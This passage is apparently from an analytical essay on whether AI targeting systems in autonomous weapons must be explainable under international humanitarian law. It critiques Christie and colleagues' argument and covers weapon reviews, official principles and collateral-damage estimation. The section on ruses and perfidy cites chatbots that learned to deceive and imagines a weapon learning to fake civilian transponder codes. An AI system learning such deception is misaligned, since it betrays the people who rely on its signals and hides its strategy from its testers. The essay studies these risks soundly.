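This is 0.1% for the ordinary lorries but 9.5% for those carrying refugees. A drone could therefore score perfectly on 30 pictures and still attack almost one refugee lorry in ten. The test provides no figure for situations that nobody thought to photograph.

An explanation can show testers which cases to test next. Suppose they mask parts of the images and find that a dirt track raises the drone's score almost as much as a canvas cover does. They then photograph civilian lorries on dirt tracks and find that the drone flags 20% of them, against 2% of civilian lorries in general. Without the explanation, they would have found this only if somebody had thought to look for it. Kwik and van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, compare this use of explanations to an exam in which students have to show their reasoning, because a correct answer can hide a complete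 misunderstanding.

They also note that reviewers can approve a weapon conditionally. In this case, the reviewers might approve the drone for use on paved roads only. A commander can follow that restriction without knowing anything about neural networks.

Reviewers must also reject any weapon that is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or control its effects. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) raises the question of whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcomes. A case that Kwik and van Engers cite suggests that it can. The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal regarded the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because its users could not direct it at specific targets in Zagreb. The problem was where the rockets might land, and a perfect explanation of their flight would not have changed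 that. By the same reasoning, a classifier that nobody can explain could meet this requirement if tests showed that it reliably identified military objects in the conditions planned for its use.

Kwik and van Engers would probably reply that such tests are never complete. On their reading, a weapon isn't adequately controllable if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave in ways nobody could foresee, and that possibility is hard to rule out for an opaque system. They accept that the law has never required perfect accuracy, and urge states to consider what standard of reliability would be acceptable, perhaps expressed as a number. Without an agreed standard, reviewers in two countries could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

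### During an attack: commanders and operators

The central legal argument of *Algorithmic fog of war* concerns the commander who sends the weapon. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Before an attack, a commander must estimate the civilian harm to expect and take feasible precautions against it.
2. The harm depends on how the weapon will respond to the circumstances, including the people and vehicles nearby and anything the enemy does to deceive it.
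3. If the weapon is fully opaque, the commander can't foresee those responses.
4. She therefore can't tell whether the harm would be excessive, or which precautions would work.
5. By using the weapon anyway, she risks breaching her duties under IHL.

Kwik and van Engers conclude that a state arguably cannot use fully opaque AI in weapons and still comply with IHL, although no rule prohibits opaque AI as such.

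Step 3 is the most doubtful, because a commander can rely on a tested error rate much as a gunner relies on a range table without understanding the physics behind it. The step is much more convincing when conditions differ from those in the tests. If the enemy starts covering army lorries with the tarpaulins that local farmers use, the old error rate no longer applies, and a commander who knows nothing else about the drone can only guess how often it will make mistakes.

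Kwik and van Engers concede much of this. They think it unrealistic to expect anyone to audit an algorithm while lives are at stake, and say the commander needs a "reasonable understanding" of how the weapon will work in the situation. They cite a suggestion that it would probably be enough to know how changes in the inputs affect the outputs, provided engineers establish this during development and pass it on. This makes their conclusion narrower than it first sounds. The drone's classifier is a black box, but it isn't *fully* opaque, because engineers who mask parts of an image are already learning how its inputs affect its outputs.

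Their main example of a failure to pass on such knowledge is the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Later analysis found that a main contributor was a failure to look properly for the system's weaknesses during design, so the operators didn't know about them. A warning about the conditions in which the Patriot misidentified aircraft might have prevented the deaths, even if no one could have explained each identification as it appeared.

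The campaign group Article 36, named after the rule on weapon reviews, wants a ban on systems that their operators can't effectively understand. It expects commanders to know a weapon's target profile, without having to be programmers. The profile is everything that would cause the weapon to attack, including objects nobody intends to hit. For the drone, a commander would need to know that covered farm trailers also tend to score above 0.90.

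Operators who must confirm or stop a particular attack have a better claim to an explanation of the output behind it, because the drone's error rate describes lorries in general and they have to decide about the one on the screen. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expected explanations to help supervisors notice early mistakes in a weapon's targeting. Bell (2025), in *Navigating the Minefield*, a research paper by a US Army colonel, counts interpretability as part of meaningful human control, along with awareness of the situation, the ability to intervene and clear accountability.

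Suppose the screen shows that the dirt track contributed most of the score of 0.91. The operator then has good reason to hold fire. But if the canvas cover contributed most, she learns why the software flagged the lorry but not whether it is military, since many civilian hauliers also use canvas. To find that out, she needs more evidence about the lorry, such as a second camera angle or a report of where it loaded. Explanations of single outputs are therefore better at exposing bad flags than at confirming good ones, and they don't help an operator who has no time to read them.

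If the drone operates off the loop, nobody reads its explanations during the attack. Salmanowitz suggested that a weapon could check its own explanation and engage only if the explanation met set criteria. For example, programmers might let the drone fire only when the vehicle, not the road, accounts for most of the score. This could prevent some mistakes, provided that the explanation reflects what the network computed, which is difficult to establish. But the check is another automated test, so engineers would have to measure how often it failed, as they do with the classifier.

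### After a strike: investigators

Suppose the drone destroys a haulier's lorry carrying flour. Investigators have to establish why. The 2% error rate implies that a few mistaken strikes were likely, but it can't show whether this was one of those expected errors. The enemy might have tampered with the lorry's appearance, a software update might have changed the classifier, or an officer might have lowered the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 that morning. These causes call for different remedies. If forty other drones run the same software, the army also needs to know quickly whether they share the fault.

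Spazian and colleagues divide this work into understanding why the system behaved as it did, understanding why the attack had the effects it had, and judging whether the people involved reasonably anticipated those effects and took reasonable steps to avoid undue harm. The answers depend on human decisions as much as on the classifier, so a good explanation of the flag would settle only part of the inquiry.

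Kwik and van Engers argue that explanations are needed at this stage because the duty to suppress violations includes preventing them from happening again, so a user must find and correct the cause of a malfunction. But they add that a user who cannot fix the cause can withdraw the weapon. An army could therefore meet this part of its duty without any explanation, by grounding all forty-one drones. Most armies would not want to do that during a war, so they have a selfish reason to prefer weapons whose failures they can diagnose.

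The investigation depends on which records survive. As Kwik and van Engers note, evidence is especially hard to recover when a system destroys itself on hitting its target. Such a drone would have to transmit the image, the software version, the threshold and its orders before impact, which it couldn't do while the enemy was jamming its radio link. If the records survive, engineers can later run the same image through the same network, mask parts of the image, and examine the result, so the drone doesn't need to have produced an explanation at the time.

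Explanations also affect who can be blamed, because courts seldom punish people for outcomes they could not have foreseen. Kwik and van Engers discuss Michael Coscia, a trader convicted in the United States over software that placed false orders to manipulate the market. The court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for software that could do this. If he had asked only for software that made a profit, and it had learned to place false orders by itself, prosecutors would have struggled to prove intent. Similarly, a commander who knows nothing about how her weapon works could use her ignorance as a defence.

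An explanation produced after the strike doesn't remove that defence, because it can't show what she knew beforehand. A signed warning about dirt tracks would be much better evidence. Spazian and colleagues describe a harder case, in which the review found no specific fault and nobody had reason to expect the one that killed someone. Every autonomous system fails at some point, so some kind of harm was foreseeable, but it may not be possible to hold anyone responsible for that particular failure.

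Other campaigners want explanations for people outside the army as well. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* notes that civilian rules on automated data processing already require explanations, including to people harmed by the processing. The group argues that a similar requirement for weapons would rule out some designs, give national reviewers a basis for scrutiny and make legal judgements easier. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls on states to acknowledge that military AI creates new difficulties for transparency and accountability. It also warns that the standard of civilian protection may fall as armies accept probabilistic outputs in place of qualitative judgements. Explanations could help people detect that decline, but even an army with excellent explanations could still rely on a score where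 a person should have made the judgement.

### What the official principles require

Governments have adopted principles that seem to answer these demands, but their vocabulary varies a good deal. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, notes that "transparency" can cover explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability.

The United States adopted five principles for military AI in 2020, on the recommendation of an advisory panel, the Defense Innovation Board. One is that AI should be "traceable". According to the Department of Defense's *A Closer Look*, this means that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" of the technology, how engineers develop it and how people operate it. NATO included a principle of "explainability and traceability" in its 2021 AI strategy, and Britain's defence ministry included one of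 "understanding" in its 2022 policy on military AI.

Those principles apply to all military AI, while Directive 3000.09 is the American policy on autonomy in weapons. The Department of Defense revised the directive in January 2023, adding a requirement for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". In an annotated copy published by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre connects the new clause to deep learning, which took off only after the Pentagon wrote the original directive in 2012.

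| Text | What people must be able to understand | Who must understand it | Means of achieving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, "traceable" (2020) | The technology, its development and its operation | "Relevant personnel" | Auditable methods, data sources and design documents |
| NATO, "explainability and traceability" (2021) | AI applications | Nobody specified | Reviews, verification and validation by NATO or its members |
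| UK, "understanding" (2022) | AI systems and their outputs | "Relevant individuals" | Mechanisms for understanding that designers build in |
| US, Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Technologies and data sources, and the operator's interface | "Relevant personnel" and trained operators | Auditable technology, staff who can explain it, and a clear interface |

The American principle of 2020 is mostly about documentation and training, so an army could comply with it without achieving traceability as Christie and colleagues define it. NATO uses both "explainability" and "traceability" in its heading, but then calls for applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", which is looser than either of their definitions.

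The British principle is the only one of the four that explicitly covers outputs. The accompanying text acknowledges that some machine-learning systems are difficult to explain fully. It requires only that either the systems or their outputs can be audited, to a level that satisfies the people accountable for them.

Of the four texts, only Directive 3000.09 uses "explainable" in the requirement itself, and it requires people to give the explanation. An engineer who can describe how the classifier works and where its training pictures came from arguably meets that standard, even if she can't explain why it flagged a particular lorry. The separate rule on interfaces helps operators understand what the weapon is doing and what they need to do, which is also different from explaining a classification. All four texts use "appropriate" or "appropriately" without defining a minimum.

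Directive 3000.09 was still American policy in spring 2026. It requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Under the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver.

The status of the 2020 principles is less certain. The Pentagon has kept them online, but that doesn't prove they are still in force. The Department of Defense's announcement of the 2023 directive is better evidence, because it lists consistency with the principles among the requirements for weapons that use AI. As long as the directive stands unchanged, its users have to apply the principles. In 2024, NATO revised its strategy and kept its principles, and Britain issued more detailed instructions for applying its own.

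### Explaining each output or knowing the limits

Requiring an explanation for every output is much more demanding than requiring people to understand a system's limits. One drone might display an explanation such as "canvas cover and six wheels" with every object it flags, even though nobody has established where the drone fails. Another might display only a score, but its testers and commanders know that it is unreliable on dirt tracks and after dusk, and it transmits its images and settings before every strike.

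A commander could plan a lawful attack with the second drone on a paved road at noon, if the tests were good. The first drone would produce its explanations only once a lorry was in view, too late to help her decide whether to send it to that road. Reviewers and commanders mostly need to know the system's limits. The ICRC's proposed prohibition is similar, since it depends on whether people can sufficiently understand, predict and explain a weapon's *effects*. An operator who confirms individual targets could benefit from an explanation of each flag, if she has time to use it. Investigators need to be able to explain any output that led to a suspect strike, but they can do so afterwards from good records.

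A serious objection to settling for knowledge of a system's limits is that nobody knows all of them. Kwik and van Engers quote two computer scientists, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who say that for complex tasks nobody can list every scenario in which a system may fail. An adaptive enemy makes this worse by looking for scenarios missing from the list. An officer who knows only that the drone is right about 98% of civilian lorries on paved roads can't predict what it will do when the army covers its lorries with farm tarpaulins. If she knows that it relies on the colour of the cover, she can guess that it will miss them, and that a farmer who buys army-surplus canvas is in danger.

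That is a good argument for understanding what the classifier responds to, beyond listing its known failures, but not for requiring an explanation with every flag. Engineers could learn a great deal about the drone's dependence on colour by replaying a few hundred images before launch, and could tell the commander the result in one sentence.

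## The argument of Christie and colleagues against an absolute requirement

NATO's principle calls for AI applications to be "appropriately understandable" but does not specify how much understanding is appropriate. Christie, Ertan and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Regulating lethal autonomous weapon systems* that some algorithms may not need to be understandable at all.

Their paper went online in 2023 and appeared in an issue of the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2024. It is a conceptual study, for which they collected no data and tested no software. They rely on other people's publications for empirical claims, such as the claim that explainable systems tend to be less accurate. The first author, Edward Hunter Christie, had earlier co-written an article on NATO's AI strategy for the alliance's magazine.

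Much of the paper surveys scholarship and government policy up to 2022, so it does not cover the January 2023 update to the American Directive 3000.09. The paper describes the directive as due for an update that would probably change little in its form, but the update added the clause on technologies that relevant personnel can explain.

### "Absolute" and "necessary"

Christie and colleagues first grant that armies have good reasons to want both explainability and traceability. Without traceability, investigators could not identify the actors in a chain of decisions, which makes accountability hard to enforce. Engineers need explainability to find out whether bias caused a decision. People can govern a system only if they know roughly which inputs will produce which outputs.

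Christie and colleagues then ask whether explainability should be "absolute" and whether it should be "necessary". An absolute requirement would demand complete explainability. If explainability is necessary, every system needs at least some of it. They argue that explainability and traceability are desirable, but neither absolute nor necessary. They read NATO's text as rejecting only the absolute requirement, because an algorithm that must be "appropriately understandable" apparently has to pass some benchmark above zero. They propose a proviso under which the benchmark could be zero.

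Christie and colleagues oppose an absolute requirement for explainability because autonomous weapons often depend on deep neural networks for perception and decision-making, and nobody can currently explain those networks fully. An army that required full explanations would have to do without such weapons, and an enemy without that requirement would gain an advantage.

This argument shows what an army would lose by obeying the rule. It won't persuade people who want to keep black boxes out of weapons, because they see that loss as the purpose of the rule. This part of the case also depends heavily on Christie and colleagues' working assumption that military necessity and economic efficiency make some autonomous weapons inevitable.

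Rejecting even a minimum is the bolder claim. The paper offers three arguments for it, from accuracy, secrecy and trust.

### Accuracy

The first argument runs as follows:

1. For some tasks, a black box is more accurate than any explainable system that could replace it.
2. A less accurate weapon kills more civilians and loses more battles, and one failure can give the enemy an opening to do further damage.
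3. Explanations help people understand an error after it has happened, which is only a "conceptual" benefit.
4. Preventing deaths matters more than a conceptual benefit.
5. A rule that required some explainability from every weapon would therefore sometimes cost lives and bring too little in return.

The first premise is fairly modest. Some researchers call the trade-off between accuracy and explainability a myth, but Christie and colleagues reply in a footnote that they need it to hold only in some cases. Where it does hold, the argument is strong. Suppose a black box wrongly flags 1% of civilian lorries and the best explainable system wrongly flags 3%. Over 10,000 civilian lorries, the explainable system makes 200 more mistakes, and engineers' ability to explain them does little to help the drivers.

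In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London makes a comparable case about medicine. He accepts that the most powerful methods predict more accurately but give us less access to "the knowledge within the machine". But doctors often understand causes only partly, and he thinks that in such a field explaining a result can matter less than producing and verifying it. Verification is much harder in war, because an army that has burned a lorry may never learn who was in it, whereas a hospital can follow its patients for years.

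London also describes a more demanding kind of explanation, which the computer scientist William Swartout called justification. It shows why a system's action is reasonable given the principles of the field and what people know about causes in it. A doctor might justify a treatment by explaining how the drug acts on the disease. For the drone, a justification would have to connect the canvas cover to the lorry's use by an army, and saying that canvas raised the score doesn't do that. Much of the scepticism about explanations is about the less demanding kind.

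The problem with the accuracy argument is its third premise, because testers can use explanations to make a weapon more accurate before it is deployed. In the earlier example, they masked parts of the images and so discovered that the drone wrongly flagged 20% of civilian lorries on dirt tracks. If the drone then met 1,000 of those lorries, it would wrongly flag 200. If engineers first retrained it and cut the rate to 2%, it would wrongly flag 20. That gain in accuracy is a material benefit to the drivers of the other 180 lorries.

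*It is not "accuracy vs. explainability"* (2022) reports that some deep learning applications outside war seemed highly accurate until researchers analysed them with explanation methods and found that they had succeeded "due to all the wrong reasons".

Such cases also weaken the first premise. People who call a black box more accurate usually mean that it scored better on a set of test images. If the test images share the fault of the training images, with army lorries mostly on dirt and civilian ones mostly on tarmac, a network that has learned to look for dirt will score very well. It may still do worse in the valley than a simpler system that ignores the road. The argument depends on a trade-off between explainability and accuracy on the battlefield, which is harder to measure than accuracy on test images.

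The argument is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own definitions. Engineers mask images after training, which leaves the network's weights unchanged and so does not reduce its accuracy. Yet, as the canvas cover example showed, masking can be enough to make a flag both traceable and explainable as the paper defines those words. Accuracy is at risk only if engineers replace the network with a simpler one or train it under extra constraints.

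Christie and colleagues could answer that a sentence about canvas may be untrue of the network. They cite scholars who think semantic explanations of deep learning are at best plausible stories that nobody can prove. But that answer requires a stricter definition of explainability, under which the words must also be correct. Even then, the argument would hold only for explainability. Masking still correlates outputs with inputs without reducing accuracy, so the argument gives no reason to make traceability optional, although the paper's conclusion covers both.

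### Secrecy

An attacker can fool a neural network by altering its input, sometimes in ways a person would hardly notice. Engineers have developed defences, but according to Christie and colleagues many of these work well only while the attacker doesn't know about them, and do very badly once somebody has analysed them. To explain a network, its owners have to analyse and visualise how it works, which produces information that an enemy might steal and use. An army may therefore sometimes be safer without explanations, since this information can't leak if nobody has produced it.

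The danger is real, because an enemy who read a short note saying that the drone relies on the colour of a lorry's cover would know what to repaint. But if a drone crashes and the enemy recovers its software, enemy engineers can find this out by masking images themselves, even if the officers who send the drones don't know it. Christie and colleagues make a related point when they warn that an adversary might hit on a similar solution independently.

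Cryptographers usually follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Christie and colleagues mention this principle and reply that military technology can require secrecy. That is true, but it is a reason to restrict access to the analysis. It is a reason to skip the analysis only if the army can't keep it secret, and then the army would also struggle to protect the results of the thorough black-box testing that Christie and colleagues want. A table showing that a drone misses lorries under farm tarpaulins would help an enemy about as much as an explanation of why it misses them, so an army that can keep the table secret can probably keep the explanation secret too.

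The argument works better against a design in which each drone generates explanations in flight and stores them on board, because the enemy may recover some of them whenever a drone crashes. An army could avoid this by doing the analysis at home.

Christie and colleagues also note that an algorithm whose parameters everybody could observe would in principle be predictable for everybody, including the enemy. They conclude that the enemy shouldn't be able to predict an autonomous weapon's behaviour, and that perhaps, within limits, its own side shouldn't either. Keeping the enemy from predicting it is ordinary military sense, but keeping its own side from doing so is difficult to reconcile with an attacker's duty to estimate civilian harm beforehand, unless the limits are narrow enough to let her do it. For example, a commander might not need to know which of three routes a drone will take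 to a ford, but she does need to know what it will attack when it gets there.

### Trust

Christie and colleagues argue that people can trust a system without knowing how it works, contrary to a common assumption. They point out that professionals such as radiologists already rely on black boxes, often with human oversight. In their view, a system that keeps producing accurate predictions is bound to win the trust of the people who work with it, though researchers may stay sceptical for theoretical reasons and the public for ideological ones.

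The argument plausibly describes when people *will* trust a weapon, but whether to require explanations depends on when they *ought* to. Suppose an operator watches the drone over paved roads for three months, sees nothing go wrong and comes to trust it. Her unit then moves to a valley full of dirt tracks. She still trusts the drone there, although her reasons for trusting it no longer apply. She may also have trusted it too much on the paved roads, because the fires that destroyed the lorries would also have destroyed the evidence of many of its mistakes.

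*Trust in AI* (2022) makes a more careful case for black boxes. It ties trust to a "contract", a particular thing that people rely on a system to do. If a black box clearly fulfils the contract better than a transparent model does, it is more trustworthy. Explanations can raise trust without justifying it, and people also have to decide whether to trust the explanation itself. On this account, a good record can justify trust as well as produce it, a step that the argument of Christie and colleagues lacks. But the contract has to be specific. If a system has a good record of telling army lorries from civilian ones on paved roads in daylight, that record supports trust only in its ability to do that under those conditions.

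#### What "a low rate of false positives" means

To support their argument about trust, Christie and colleagues quote a passage saying that it would seem reasonable to rely on an automated assessment with "a very low rate of 'false positives'" if certain other conditions hold. Whether such reliance is reasonable depends a great deal on what the quoted phrase means.

Suppose (again with invented numbers) that engineers cut the drone's error rate on civilian vehicles from 2% to 1%. 10,000 vehicles use a road, and 100 of them are military. The drone flags 95 of the military vehicles and 1% of the 9,900 civilian ones, which is 99. In total it flags 194 vehicles, and 51% of them are civilian.

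By the usual measure this drone is very accurate, because it classified 9,896 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, or just under 99%. But a drone that never flagged anything would be more accurate on this road, with 9,900 classified correctly.

Two quantities share the everyday name "rate of false positives". Statisticians call the first the *false positive rate*. It is the share of civilian vehicles that the drone flags, here 1%. The second is the *false discovery rate*, the share of flagged vehicles that are civilian, here 51%. They are connected by the formula

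*D* = *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *d* × *b*]

where *D* is the false discovery rate, *f* the false positive rate, *d* the share of military vehicles that the drone finds, and *b* the share of all vehicles that are military. An operator looking at a flagged lorry needs to know *D*. A low false positive rate doesn't guarantee a low *D* when *b* is small. A low false discovery rate escapes the problem, because it already takes the traffic on the road into account. To bring *D* down to 5% on this road, the drone could wrongly flag only five civilian vehicles, or about one in 2,000.

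The paper attributes the passage to "GGE conclusions", but it comes from *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a working paper the United States submitted to the group. The passage discusses a person who receives an automated assessment and then decides whether to strike. It makes the answer depend in particular on how well the machine avoids mistaking civilian objects for military ones, whether the operator gives its assessment proper weight beside other information, and how urgent the decision is. The first factor seems to be the false positive rate, the one that can mislead.

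However, the United States attached other conditions to its example of reasonable reliance. The operational context has to corroborate the assessment, for instance through intelligence reports of the same threat, combat has to be under way, and the attack has to meet the other requirements of IHL. The United States also suggests comparing the machine's false positives with those of a person doing the same job. Christie and colleagues quote the conditions about corroboration and combat, but leave out the comparison with a person and the condition about the rest of IHL. They then conclude that "accuracy simply implies reasonable trust in an operational context".

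The American text doesn't support anything so simple, and the arithmetic shows why corroboration matters. Suppose there are intelligence reports that an army column is using the road, so that half the traffic is now military, as on the supply track in the earlier example. The false discovery rate then falls from 51% to about 1%. The drone is no more accurate than before, but the intelligence makes it reasonable to rely on the flag, provided that the intelligence came from a separate source. A report that analysts compiled from the drone's own flags last week would add nothing.

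False positives can also arise outside the classifier. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the use of such software into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location, and looks for precautions that reduce false positives at each stage. Software might classify an army lorry correctly but give its position from an hour ago, where a bus is now standing. The detector's 1% figure does not include that kind of error.

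#### Wood on reliability and restraint

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood also thinks that armies can trust opaque systems, but he distinguishes several meanings of trust. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, builds on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman into how ordinary people use words connected with trust. They found that "trustworthy" has four groups of meanings: capable, reliable, sincere and ethical. The first two concern performance and the last two morals.

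Wood imagines an opaque military system that works as its designers intended in every test, under many different conditions. People could reasonably call it capable and reliable. If it also held fire whenever a target was unclear or the expected civilian harm was high, they might, a little awkwardly, call it ethical. He concludes that trust doesn't require transparency, and adds that we trust other people without seeing how they reach their decisions.

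These distinctions so far support Christie and colleagues, but they also count against their equation of accuracy with trust. A system could find and hit enemy vehicles every time without taking account of nearby civilians, and its record of hits would not show whether it ever holds back. Wood points out that a safeguard against civilian harm can make a weapon less reliable at striking but more trustworthy morally. Proportionality often requires an attacker not to fire at a target she could certainly destroy, so a test that counts only destroyed targets would give the weapon a lower score for obeying the law.

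He is also more doubtful about explanations than many who want to require them. An explanation can help an operator only if she already trusts both the system and the explanation. If a system explains everything, some of its explanations will seem wrong to her, which may damage her trust more than no explanation would. He does not oppose research on explainable AI, which he thinks could reduce some of the risks.

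Wood proposes that people treat opaque weapons roughly as handlers treat working dogs. A handler can't see into the dog's mind, but she trains it, learns when it is likely to misbehave, and takes responsibility for letting it off the leash. This assigns responsibility sensibly, and Wood is right that people who use a machine every day often notice trouble before they can say what is wrong. The comparison is weaker for software that changes. A dog changes little from one day to the next, but an overnight update can give a drone a different classifier, and the handler's feel for the old one may then mislead her. A software fault can also affect every drone running the same software, whereas a fault in one dog doesn't imply the same fault in others.

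### The safeguards that remain

Christie and colleagues want a full set of validation techniques to support any deployment, with testers treating the system as a black box and measuring its accuracy and resistance to attack. They also want people to document who is responsible for what throughout the process. They write that, with current or foreseeable technology, a weapon needs a human in or on the loop wherever autonomous operation would pose a significant risk to compliance with IHL. They think a weapon could operate entirely by itself in very few situations, because machine learning handles context poorly.

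Christie and colleagues' position is therefore narrower than the phrase "zero explainability" suggests. For the lorry drone, they would accept an unexplained classifier if it had passed demanding tests and a supervisor could stop each attack. In a place like the open sea, with no civilian shipping nearby, they might accept it without a supervisor.

However, Christie and colleagues themselves doubt both of the main safeguards. They say that traditional comprehensive testing will miss some of the scenarios a weapon will face in battle, and that the amount of data and the speed of decisions severely limit what a human in the loop can oversee. Operators may also trust the machine too much, or too little because it is opaque. Explanations could help testers find the scenarios they have left out. It seems odd that the paper makes explanation optional when Christie and colleagues expect the tests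 to have gaps.

### Ruses, perfidy and learned deception

The paper's second case study is about weapons that deceive. IHL allows *ruses of war*, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and false information, but Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by *perfidy*. Perfidy means leading an adversary to believe that they are entitled to legal protection, or obliged to grant it, with the intent to betray that belief.

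In one of the paper's cases, an army announces its surrender on a battlefield where people and machines are fighting together. Everyone would expect it to stand down its autonomous weapons. Christie and colleagues say it would be perfidy if one of those weapons then made a surprise attack on enemy soldiers.

In another case, a weapon lies on the ground, apparently wrecked. When soldiers approach to examine it or take parts, it reactivates and attacks them. Christie and colleagues call this perfidy as well. But if the enemy had sent a robot to collect the parts, the weapon could lawfully have destroyed it by the same trick, because the rule protects only people. Similarly, they argue that soldiers may lawfully pretend to surrender to a machine in order to destroy it, because nobody is killed, injured or captured.

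The case of the wrecked weapon is more doubtful than Christie and colleagues suggest. The article's example is someone who pretends to be incapacitated by wounds or sickness, and the law protects wounded people. It doesn't protect broken machines, and Christie and colleagues themselves say that there is no limit to the lawful destruction of machines. Soldiers who approach the wreck are relying on its being harmless, but probably not on any rule of law, so playing dead might be a lawful ruse. Engineers would have to settle this before they could program a weapon to avoid unlawful tricks.

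A weapon could also learn tricks that no engineer considered. Christie and colleagues cite *Deal or no deal?* (2017), in which Lewis and colleagues found that negotiating chatbots had learned to deceive although nobody had designed them to. An algorithm can learn a deceptive move through millions of trials without modelling its opponent's beliefs. If the training rewards a weapon for surviving and eliminating targets, a lawful ruse and an act of perfidy can earn the same score, so a high score doesn't show that the weapon acted lawfully.

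Christie and colleagues concede that making sure a weapon's learned strategies respect the rules on deception seems to require people to understand and explain how the weapon arrives at them. The American working paper does not help, because a footnote excludes perfidy from its scope. Yet Christie and colleagues do not include explanation when they list what a weapon would need to deceive lawfully. They name technical ability, accuracy in telling apart the people and objects it meets, secrecy, and an exceptionally high degree of trust.

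Someone defending the thesis could say that rules and tests would be enough. Engineers could forbid the weapon to fire at people who approach after it has been lying still, and testers could stage that situation to check that it obeys. Christie and colleagues hint at this when they say that an algorithm may do nothing unethical if engineers constrain it to avoid unlawful deception. This method works only for tricks that somebody has already thought of.

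Suppose that a weapon controls its own transponder and learns that enemy gunners hold fire when it transmits a civilian code. The paper treats false military codes as a lawful ruse, but not false civilian ones. In the log of a simulated battle, the change of code might look like a routine radio setting. If testers blocked the civilian code and saw the weapon's survival rate fall sharply, they would know what it had learned. That finding would count as traceability in the paper's sense, and putting it into words would make it an explanation too.

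How much the concession limits the thesis depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon. A drone that only classifies lorries, on a route and with tactics chosen by people, has little opportunity to invent a deception, so Christie and colleagues can still argue that good tests may be enough without explanations. But they reserve "autonomous" for machines that adapt to their environment, and they say that such machines will have to come up with winning strategies by themselves. On that definition, the exception could apply to any of the weapons the paper set out to discuss.

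## Whether proportionality can be reduced to numbers

Testers can count how often a drone mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one. They can check an estimate of civilian harm in a similar way, but not the decision that the harm would be excessive. Armed forces have calculated such estimates for years, but they have no agreed procedure for deciding whether the harm would be excessive. The United States used to set a number that is easy to mistake for such a procedure.

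### How armed forces estimate civilian harm

The military term for this is collateral damage estimation. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the procedure in detail. The Pentagon has since replaced that edition with one that Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, describes as classified. The method seems to remain in use, because in August 2026 the Joint Chiefs of Staff still listed a casualty worksheet among their training course materials. France has its own manual, *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), published by CICDE, its joint centre for military doctrine.

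The American procedure starts from five questions, which in plain words are:

1. Has somebody positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method spare them and still do the job?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties would the attack cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

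Analysts answer the second and third questions by drawing a hazard area around the target and looking for civilian objects inside it. If they find none, they call the estimate "low" and stop. The first hazard area is large because it has to allow for almost any conventional weapon in the American inventory. At each of the next three levels, the analysts shrink it by restricting the attack, first to guided munitions, then to a particular warhead, then to a fuze that sets the warhead off underground or inside the target building.

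Even these circles depend on a choice about acceptable risk. At the first three levels, someone chose to set the edge at the distance where a person standing in the open in a summer uniform has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound.

If civilians are still inside the smallest circle, the analysts go to a fifth level and estimate casualties:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet / 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

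The density comes from a table of building types, unless the analysts have better intelligence. The casualty factor is either 1.0 or 0.25.

Suppose the army lorry has stopped beside a roadside tea house. The building has one floor of 2,000 square feet, and half of it lies in the outer ring of the hazard area, where the factor for people indoors is 0.25. With invented densities, the worksheet looks like this:

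| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Affected area, in thousands of square feet | 1 | 1 |
| People per 1,000 square feet | 12 | 2 |
| Casualty factor | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Estimated casualties, rounded up | 3 | 1 |

If the inner half of the circle touched any part of the building, the factor would be 1.0 and the daytime estimate would be 12. Moving the aim point a few metres can therefore quadruple the estimate. The Joint Chiefs recognise that the figure is rough and tell analysts never to present it as a precise "casualty count".

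They also note that the method doesn't cover weapons that malfunction, cars and pedestrians whose presence nobody could have predicted, or secondary explosions. If the lorry is full of shells, they may do more damage to the tea house than the drone's missile, but the estimate of three casualties doesn't account for them.

According to a footnote in the manual, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. The worksheet can't account for this risk because analysts fill it in only after someone has confirmed that the target is military. If one in ten confirmed targets is actually a civilian lorry with two people in it, each strike adds 0.2 expected civilian deaths that the estimate omits.

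Better software could improve much of this. A camera that counted people going into the tea house would give a better estimate than a density table. For a moving lorry, the manual suggests drawing circles around the buildings along its route and striking only while it is between the circles, which a machine with a good map could do faster than a person. Defense Daily also reports the argument that planners could recalibrate the process if American estimates are systematically too low or too high. They could do that because investigators can sometimes establish how many casualties a strike caused and compare that number with the forecast.

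### What a casualty cut-off leaves to the commander

Under the 2015 manual, analysts compared their casualty estimate with a *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*, a number set in the rules of engagement for each operation. The president or the secretary of defense normally chose this number, but regional commanders could set their own if neither had done so.

If the cut-off is two, only the daytime strike on the lorry exceeds it, so the analysts mark the target "Night attack only". If the estimate is above the cut-off at every hour, they call it "high", and the strike needs approval from the secretary of defense or the president, unless one of them has delegated that power.

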